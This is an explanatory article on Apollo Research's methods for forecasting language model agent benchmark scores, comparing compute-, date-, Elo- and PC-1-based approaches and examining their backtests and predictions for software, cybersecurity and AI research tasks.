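# Apollo Research's methods for forecasting the capabilities of language model agents

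## What do the forecasts predict, and what are the six methods?

A language model agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and take many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They then used one of them to forecast, up to early 2027, how well the best agents would do at software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks.

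The four authors, Govind Pimpale, Axel Højmark, Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn, did the work in the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, together with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a web summary published with the paper in February, says forecasts are useful because agents that operate on their own will affect society and the economy, and people can prepare better if they have some idea of what is coming and when.

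### What earlier methods left out

Researchers were already forecasting benchmark scores. A method that David Owen published in 2024 uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's score to the logarithm of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues point out in *Sloth* (2024) that Owen's forecasts ignore which family a model belongs to. (The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are one family.) This makes the method easy to apply widely but less accurate, because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute.

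Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with those differences by relating compute to a measure of general capability, and that measure to scores. They assume that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that the relation between capability and score is the same for every model. The approach also worked for agents. On two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they left the top tenth of models out of the fit and closely predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models. However, GPT-4 already existed, and they estimated its capability from its scores on ordinary tests.

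Maia Polo and colleagues developed Sloth to predict the performance of models that nobody had trained yet. It estimates a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Sloth also gives each model family its own efficiency, which it can estimate from a single smaller model in that family.

The earlier methods did not quite suit Pimpale and colleagues. A curve fitted to all models describes the typical model, but people preparing for what AI agents might do need to know about the best one. The data were also a problem, because Sloth needs parameter and token counts, which the leading developers seldom publish, and the method of Ruan and colleagues needs benchmark scores from comparable prompts.

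Apollo Research forecasts the performance of frontier models. It counts a model as on the frontier if no model with a lower input value scores higher. Suppose three models come out in January, March and June and score 20%, 15% and 30%. With release date as the input, the January and June models are on the frontier, but the March model is not, because the January model scored higher. Sorting the same three by training compute may give a different frontier, since a model then only has to match or beat the models trained with less compute. With either input, the rule discards most of the data, and Apollo Research lists the small number of frontier models among the main weaknesses of the forecasts.

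### The two input variables

Every forecast starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Release dates are public and need no processing. They also stand in for everything that improves with time, such as compute, algorithms and data, so a forecast based on release date assumes that these together will keep improving at their past pace.

Compute is closer to a cause of capability, but the raw count can mislead. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens uses roughly C = 6ND FLOP. Two models with the same C can differ considerably in quality, depending on how their developers split the budget between size and data. A common rule of thumb puts the best split near 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small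 model trained for very long is cheap to operate afterwards. Much of that extra training adds little capability, but it all counts toward the FLOP total.

To correct for this the authors use scaled FLOP: the least compute that would have reached the same estimated loss with an optimal split. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The estimate comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

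L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for training on only D tokens. For a given loss, compute is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point at which one per cent more parameters and one per cent more data would help equally. Writing l for L − E, this gives

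N = [A(α+β)/(lβ)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α+β)/(lα)]^(1/β)

and scaled FLOP is six times their product.

For example, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (1,875 tokens per parameter) has a raw compute of 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the parameter penalty is 0.175 and the data penalty is 0.084, for a loss of about 1.95. An optimal split reaches the same loss with about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6×10^23 FLOP, so the scaled compute is half the raw compute.

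Scaling can also change the order of models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took 5.9×10^23 FLOP, less than the small model in the example. After scaling, Chinchilla has the higher figure, at 4.9×10^23 compared with 3.6×10^23 for the small model.

How far Chinchilla comes out ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model depends on the formula's constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a plot and found that the published constants fit them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting procedure stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the 8-billion-parameter model scales to only 1.3×10^23 FLOP, while Chinchilla keeps practically all of its 5.9×10^23. This widens the gap between the two models from about 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold.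 The wider gap affects the forecasts, whereas an error that shrank every model's figure by the same factor would not, because the forecasts use the logarithm of compute and the fitted intercept would absorb it.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula only to training runs of at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the formula, fitted on small training runs, predicted the loss of larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew. Scaled FLOP is better than raw FLOP for comparing models with very different splits, but it is still a rough estimate.

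### Elo and PC-1

Four of the six methods use an intermediate capability metric, a single number for a model's general ability. Apollo Research tries two such metrics.

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Language models compete on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one before learning which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, listed GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 and Llama 2 70B at 1069. Given those ratings, voters should have preferred GPT-4 Turbo about 70% of the time.

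These ratings are still called Elo scores, though they are no longer calculated with the Elo method. Chess federations update a player's rating after every game, so recent games count for more. This makes sense for people, who improve or decline, but most language models don't change after release. LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each language model has a fixed strength and finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable, regardless of their order. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give better statistical estimation as the reason for the change.

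Adding the same number to every Elo rating changes no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. Ratings also have no upper limit, which makes trends easier to extrapolate. The scale could drift if voters grow more demanding as models improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is fairly reassuring for Elo, which depends on which model wins. It doesn't show whether the models whose chat answers people prefer also make the best agents, and the Elo-based methods have to assume that they mostly do.

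Ruan and colleagues calculate their metric, PC-1, from benchmark scores rather than human votes. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the table is repetition. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. For two positively correlated benchmarks with equal spread, both weights are about 0.71, so a model 20 points above average on one and 10 points above average on the other has a PC-1 of about 21.

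Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and found that PC-1 alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. PC-1 was in effect a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. Within a model family, it also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, which makes it a candidate for forecasting. The practical drawback is that every model needs scores on the same tests under similar conditions.

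### Three equations, six methods

Let x be the input variable (release date or the logarithm of scaled FLOP), z the capability metric and y the benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The function σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where its value is one half. The other letters are constants fitted to data.

- One-step methods: y = σ(ax + b)
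- Two-step methods, from input to capability: z = cx + d
- Two-step methods, from capability to score: y = σ(ez + f)

The one-step equation assumes that scores on a new benchmark follow a symmetrical curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off near 100%. The middling scores of a few frontier models then determine when the equation predicts that scores will level off.

The line z = cx + d assumes that the best available capability rises by the same amount each year, or each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The authors fit it only on frontier models, because weaker models would pull it below the frontier. It is doubtful that frontier progress is that steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, a later metric of the same kind, and finds that its best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the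 two years before. A straight line fitted across that date would rise too slowly to match the growth after it.

The last equation assumes that two models of equal capability get equal scores, whatever their age or cost. If so, a mediocre model from last year is as informative about how capability turns into scores as a leading model is. Weaker models are also needed to estimate the lower part of the curve. The authors therefore fit this equation on all models, not just those at the frontier. Ruan and colleagues make a similar assumption about model families.

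Two inputs, each with no middle step or with one of two metrics, make six methods.

| Input variable | Middle step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled FLOP | none | compute → benchmark |
| Release date | none | date → benchmark |
| Scaled FLOP | PC-1 | compute → PC-1 → benchmark |
| Scaled FLOP | Elo | compute → Elo → benchmark |
| Release date | PC-1 | date → PC-1 → benchmark |
| Release date | Elo | date → Elo → benchmark |

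The two-step methods are no more flexible than the one-step methods. Substituting the line into the second-step sigmoid gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is the one-step curve with a = ec and b = ed + f. The methods differ in the evidence used to estimate the constants, so the case for a middle step depends on that evidence.

New agent benchmarks have results for few models (Apollo Research ran 17 on its software benchmark), and only some of those are on the frontier. Far more models have an Elo rating, so forecasting capability separately bases the time trend on a longer record. Apollo Research mentions this as a partial remedy for the small sample. Fitting the second sigmoid includes the models off the frontier, which a one-step method cannot use. A general metric can also be reused across benchmarks. Once forecasters have predicted Elo for January 2026, they only need to fit a new sigmoid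 for each new set of tasks.

A method that forecasts through an intermediate metric such as Elo misses anything the metric doesn't capture. If a developer trains a model specifically for long agent tasks, its scores on those tasks can be much higher than its popularity in chat suggests, and a method that predicts them from Elo will underestimate them.

### From compute to a date

A forecast that starts from compute predicts the score for a given amount of it, such as "the best model with 10^26 FLOP of training will score 60%". Predicting when that will happen requires a second forecast, of how fast training compute will grow. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the growth of pre-training compute, the compute for the first and general stage of training, at a factor of four to five a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes 34 to 40 months, so the uncertainty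 about growth alone shifts the date by about half a year.

The compute variable that Pimpale and colleagues use covers only pre-training, but models now also gain capability from reasoning training, in which they learn to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Each operation also seemed to add more capability in reasoning training than in pre-training.

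A more basic obstacle is that developers of most frontier models keep their compute figures secret, and outside estimates can be wrong. Willison (2025) posted one writer's account of such a case, in which Anthropic got in touch after an article appeared to say that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". Few wrong estimates are corrected this way. Release dates are public, as are Elo ratings for most leading models. Apollo Research based its main forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings, although this combination had come second in its own test.

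## Which method did best on past data, and why was the runner-up used?

Pimpale and colleagues compared the six methods with a backtest: they fitted each method to older models only, then checked its predictions against newer ones. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran downloadable models through the same tests. The authors used 38 models that also had a Chatbot Arena rating and known parameter and token counts. The leaderboard has six benchmarks:

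- IFEval: following precise instructions, such as a word limit
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): assorted reasoning problems
- MATH Level 5: the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions
- MuSR: reasoning over long stories, such as murder mysteries
- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on academic subjects

Apollo Research sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group, then on the two oldest, then on the three oldest, each time testing it on the next group. The models date from March 2023 to September 2024, so the test groups fall roughly in early 2024, spring 2024 and summer 2024.

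### The results

Before testing whole forecasts, Apollo Research checked how well a single number predicts a model's benchmark scores. The researchers fitted a sigmoid from each candidate number to each benchmark, using all models, not just those at the frontier. They used the newer models' actual Elo and PC-1 values, so this was not yet a forecast.

Because PC-1 is calculated from benchmark scores, the researchers left out the benchmark they were predicting. To predict MMLU-Pro, for example, they calculated PC-1 from the other five benchmarks, with weights based only on the models available up to that point. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

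| Predictor | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Scaled FLOP (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

PC-1 came from the same leaderboard as the scores it predicted, with the same prompts and grading. It might not have this advantage on agent tasks.

The authors then tested the complete methods, from input variable to benchmark score, and counted errors only on frontier models.

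| Method | RMSE, frontier models |
|---|---|
| Date → PC-1 → benchmark | 0.082 |
| Date → Elo → benchmark | 0.095 |
| Compute → PC-1 → benchmark | 0.105 |
| Compute → benchmark | 0.119 |
| Date → benchmark | 0.125 |
| Compute → Elo → benchmark | 0.197 |

The best method used release date as the input and PC-1 as the middle step, and the runner-up used release date and Elo. A middle step doesn't always help, since using compute with Elo gave the largest error of all, well above that of compute alone.

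Release date did worst in the first table but was the better input for two-step forecasts. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other in September 2024 and scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. A curve based on date predicts almost the same score for both, so it does badly on models in general. A frontier forecast leaves out the weak model and only has to predict how fast the best score rises. Release date suits that task because it also reflects improvements in algorithms and data. A method fitted to compute assumes that a given amount of compute produces as much capability as it did in the past, so its forecasts are too low when developers learn to get more from the same compute.

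*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* doesn't explain why predicting scores from compute through Elo did so badly. On the full data, a straight line from compute to Elo fits the frontier models well. All four lines from an input to a metric have an R² above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. The errors must therefore come from fitting on part of the data and extrapolating, or from the step from Elo to scores.

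The published data suggest that one cause is a model in the oldest group called Dolly 2.0. Its Elo rating is 822, while every other model in the group has at least 1005. Dolly also used the least compute in the group, so it is on the compute frontier however low its rating is. Including it more than doubles the slope of a line from compute to Elo fitted on that group's frontier.

Dolly is not on the date frontier, because the data list a better-rated model, Vicuna 7B v1.5, as older. Vicuna's listed date of March 2023 must be wrong, because its developers built it from Llama 2, which was released four months later. If Vicuna's date were corrected, Dolly would be the oldest model in the data and would also steepen the line from date to Elo. Part of the runner-up's lead over the worst method may therefore be due to this error.

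### How much the backtest proves

One wrong date can matter this much because there are few frontier models. On MMLU-Pro, with release date as the input, only four models in the three test groups are on the frontier: Qwen1.5-32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. On MuSR, a DeepSeek model from January 2024 has the highest score, so no later model counts as frontier by date, and the last two groups add no data to that part of the test. With samples this small, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is weak evidence that PC-1 is the better middle step.

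Comparing dates with compute is harder still, because each input has its own frontier. Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, is on the compute frontier for MMLU-Pro because it scored 45% with little compute. It is not on the date frontier, because the much larger Llama 3 70B had already scored 52%. The errors of the compute-based and date-based methods in the second table therefore come from partly different models.

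The tables also lack a simple baseline. A forecaster who assumed in each round that the best MMLU-Pro score so far would stay the best would have been off by at most nine points for the four frontier models above. On GPQA, all 38 models scored between 23% and 38%, so predicting 30% every time would have been off by at most eight points. The backtest ranks the six methods against each other, but it doesn't show that even the best one beats simple guesses like these.

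Some of the scores were wrong too. The data give Qwen2.5-72B 1% on MATH Level 5, although its predecessor Qwen2-72B has 38% and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B has 17%. Gemma 2 27B also has 1%, and Qwen1.5-110B has zero. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the leaderboard's grader required each answer in one prescribed sentence and marked many correct answers wrong when models phrased them differently. The grader also treated some equivalent answers as different, such as 1/3 and 0.333333.

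Hugging Face had already repaired one such fault. In July 2024 a user asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why Llama 3.1 70B had only 2.72%. In a later thread, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, another user found it listed at 31%, and leaderboard staff replied that they had corrected how the grader read answers. Pimpale and colleagues have the 31% figure, so their data include this correction. Their data don't include a larger correction that Hugging Face announced on 14 February 2025, after regrading all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. It raised the average MATH score by 4.66 points and more than doubled the scores of Qwen models.

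In the test on all models, the false 1% score gave a large error to any method that correctly predicted a high score for Qwen2.5-72B. In the frontier test, the false score removed one of the newest and strongest models from the MATH frontier. Nobody has published the backtest with corrected scores, so it is unclear whether the ranking of the methods would change.

The backtest's main weakness is how much it differs from the forecasts that followed. Its test groups cover a few months each, some as little as two, while the forecasts run about two years ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. None of the 38 models is closed, although closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic led the field, and none of the six benchmarks requires a model to act as an agent. The data also end in September 2024, just as OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its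 models trained to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues call their method "validated" in the abstract, but the backtest better supports their wording in the introduction, that it "performs competitively".

### Why the authors chose Elo

The runner-up was used mostly because almost all frontier models have the Chatbot Arena rating it needs. Not all of them have the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs, and secrecy about training compute rules out three of the six methods. The authors judged second place in the backtest "sufficiently good", which is reasonable because the top two methods performed almost equally well.

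Each metric also has a weakness over longer periods. PC-1 stops rising once models get nearly everything right on all of its benchmarks. Elo has no such ceiling, but it depends on the pool of rated models. The researchers therefore interpret a forecast of 1400, for example, as the rating a model would have among the models of early 2025. Its actual leaderboard rating at release could be quite different.

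Elo and PC-1 are also not interchangeable. Across the backtest models, the R² between them is 0.74, so about a quarter of the variation in one is not explained by the other.

### Can forecasters trust Chatbot Arena ratings?

Two months after the forecasts appeared, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) presented an audit of Chatbot Arena covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

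This inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several is likely to be one that got lucky. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

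Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also disputed a simulation in which private testing raised ratings by as much as 100 points, because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

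The size of the effect matters for forecasting. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues used for their agent forecasts, the top rating rose from 1256 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to 1335 for o1 in December 2024, or about 70 points a year. At that pace, 11 points is about two months of progress and 100 points is well over a year. A boost that went only to the newest models would make progress look faster than it was, though an equal boost to all the models would not change the measured pace.

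Developers can also train a model to please voters. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted by Willison, April 2025). The length and formatting of answers also affect votes. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted the ratings for both, GPT-4o mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. In the ratings that Pimpale and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini scored 1274, slightly above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1268.

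Arena has changed its scoring several times since then, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it tightened its filter for repeated prompts and revised the weighting that makes frequent matchups count for less. That September it started removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, and marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after release. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added corrections for both.

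Old and new ratings are therefore hard to compare. A later LMArena list for one category of prompts rates the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1387 and o1 at 1383, while Pimpale and colleagues put them at 1284 and 1335. Some of the difference comes from the choice of prompts, but anyone checking a forecast made in Elo must first reconstruct the early 2025 scale.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

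A newer metric avoids both the ceiling of PC-1 and the dependence on voters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale, using the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that difficulty.

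The formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 both have a slope of 1, and benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on benchmark 1 has a capability of 1. If it scores 27% on benchmark 2, that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. A stronger model that took only benchmark 2 and scored 50% then has a capability of 2, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on benchmark 1.

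Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, whereas standard principal component analysis, the method behind PC-1, needs a complete table. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change the fit, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

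The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

The index can keep rising as long as Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. The estimated growth of frontier capability also depends on which benchmarks are included. When they repeatedly dropped some at random, the estimate mostly ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, around a central estimate of 0.55.

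They also ran a small backtest. A straight line fitted to frontier capability up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, but the data in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest also end then.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the index to make forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best score at the time was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Cotra then converted this into a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but expected slightly less, perhaps 80%, because progress tends to slow near the top of a benchmark. For other benchmarks in the index that were far from their ceiling, Cotra forecast the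 score the index implied, without adjustment.

The index rose faster than Cotra predicted. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page listed a best score of 173. It listed Gemini 3 Pro at 153, one point lower than before, because new data can change the estimates for older models.

A single number still leaves out differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They suggest that when such specialisation is strong on a benchmark, extrapolating that benchmark's own scores may work better than using a general index.

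## What did the paper forecast for coding, cybersecurity and AI research agents?

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for software engineering, Cybench for cybersecurity and RE-Bench for AI research. They looked for benchmarks that test economically valuable skills, require many interactions with an environment, and have tasks that are difficult to solve but easy to check.

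### The three benchmarks

Each SWE-bench Verified task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers once resolved on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the edited code must pass two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the second already passes on the old code and checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The agent's score is the share of the 500 tasks it solves.

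Most of the tasks would be short jobs for a person. Reviewers judged that 196 of them would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI removed 68% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a valid solution. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks are faulty. This matters for forecasting when agents will reach 90%, because the fitted sigmoid assumes that scores can rise to 100%. If the tests for a tenth of the tasks rejected every valid solution, an agent would have to solve all the others to reach 90%.

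*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams exploit weaknesses in software to find a secret string called a flag. In one task, the target is a website whose code reveals a working username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker get past the one-time password check. An agent scores 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The fastest team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. Without hints, the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

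RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own. Each task gives the agent a weak starting solution to improve. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a result scores 0 if it matches the starting solution and 1 if it matches a reference solution. If the starting solution gets 40 on a task's own measure and the reference gets 60, an agent that gets 55 scores 0.75 and one that gets 65 scores 1.25.

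Pimpale and colleagues treat a score of 1.0 as expert-level performance, though it isn't the average expert's score. METR also had 61 experts attempt the tasks, for eight hours at a time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used such attempts to set a separate threshold for each task, counting an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

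Agents can score above 1.0 on RE-Bench by beating the reference solution, but an ordinary sigmoid with a ceiling of 1 never reaches 1.0. Pimpale and colleagues instead set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the benchmark developers' estimates of the best achievable score on each task. A score of 1.0 is therefore 60% of the way up the curve, and the predicted date for reaching it depends partly on this estimated ceiling.

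### Low and high elicitation

The researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with one deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold gave each model a Bash shell for system commands, a Python shell, and a tool for viewing and editing files. A run could last at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. If the conversation became too long for the model to process, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions. For RE-Bench, the researchers used scores that METR had shared for eight models, and they did not know METR's scaffold in detail.

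The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold, which had a limit of 50 messages, while the best public scaffold known to use it reached 62.2%. Anthropic got 49% from the newer version of the model with another simple scaffold, which had only a Bash tool and an editing tool. However, Anthropic had put a lot of work into the tool descriptions and didn't set a 50-message limit. Some of its runs took more than 100 turns, so the limit probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 49%.

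Using more computation on each task raises scores further. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by doing this and selecting among candidate edits. The lab reached 66.2% when it applied its selection method to edits from several leading systems.

Pimpale and colleagues made a low-elicitation and a high-elicitation forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They fitted the low-elicitation forecasts only to results from their own scaffold, and describe them as conservative estimates. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added scores from public leaderboards. They made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench, which had no comparable public results.

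The low forecast compares models under equal conditions, but real users will often have better scaffolds. The high forecast is closer to what the best agents can do, but it mixes very different systems, because SWE-bench accepts everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. If newer models also tend to have better scaffolds, some of the improvement that the fitted curve links to higher Elo ratings will have come from the scaffolds.

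### The SWE-bench forecast, worked by hand

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified is simple enough to reconstruct from the release dates, ratings and scores that Pimpale and colleagues published. The coefficients below come from that reconstruction, not from the paper.

The first step predicts the best Elo rating. Of the 17 models, 14 have a rating, and seven of those are on the frontier by release date. A straight line fitted to these seven rises by about 77 points a year and reaches about 1,401 on 1 January 2026.

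The second step turns that rating into a score. The best-fitting sigmoid through all 14 rated models gives about 8% at a rating of 1,201 and 21% at 1,285. A sigmoid becomes a straight line when scores are written as log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), which makes it easy to extend:

- 8% has log-odds of −2.44, and 21% has log-odds of −1.32.
- The difference is 1.12 over 84 Elo points, or 0.0133 per point.
- From 1,285 to 1,401 is 116 points, which adds 1.54 and gives log-odds of 0.22.
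- Converting back, 1/(1+e^(−0.22)) is about 55%.

Without the rounding, the result is 54%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

At this pace, the odds of solving a task nearly triple each year. The predicted score rises from 54% in January 2026 to about 77% in January 2027 and 90% in January 2028. The January 2028 date also matches the paper's forecast.

The reconstruction shows how much the forecast depends on a few models. If the line is fitted without the earliest one, GPT-3.5, the prediction for January 2026 falls to about 50%. A change of only a dozen or so Elo points is enough to cause this, because near the middle of the curve three points change the prediction by about one percentage point.

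The forecast also goes well beyond the data. The highest-rated model, o1, had an Elo of 1,335, which corresponds to a score of about 34% on the curve. Predictions above that level depend on the line continuing and on the upper half of the sigmoid mirroring the lower half.

### Does a chat rating predict agent skill?

The published scores only loosely fit the method's assumption that models with equal ratings make equally good agents. GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet have ratings one point apart, so the method predicts nearly the same SWE-bench score for both. On the simple scaffold, GPT-4o scored 21% and Claude scored 33%. The reasoning model o1-mini has a higher rating than either but scored only 18%.

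On the curve, a score of 33% corresponds to a rating nearly 50 points above Claude's. At 77 points a year, that lead equals about seven months of progress.

This is likely to make forecasts of frontier performance too low, even if the predicted Elo is exactly right. A sigmoid fitted to all the models gives the typical score at each rating, but the best agent at any time will probably score higher than its rating suggests.

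The choice of scaffold affects scores about as much as the choice of model. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 33.2% when OpenAI ran it with an open-source scaffold called Agentless, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with the simple scaffold.

### The predictions

The table gives the predicted scores for January 2026 and the predicted dates for the best agents to reach a high threshold. Pimpale and colleagues set the threshold at 90% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and at 1.0 for RE-Bench, as a sign of strong performance. Their web summary gives 95% intervals for the high-elicitation dates and for RE-Bench.

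| Benchmark | Elicitation | January 2026 | Threshold | Predicted date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | high | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

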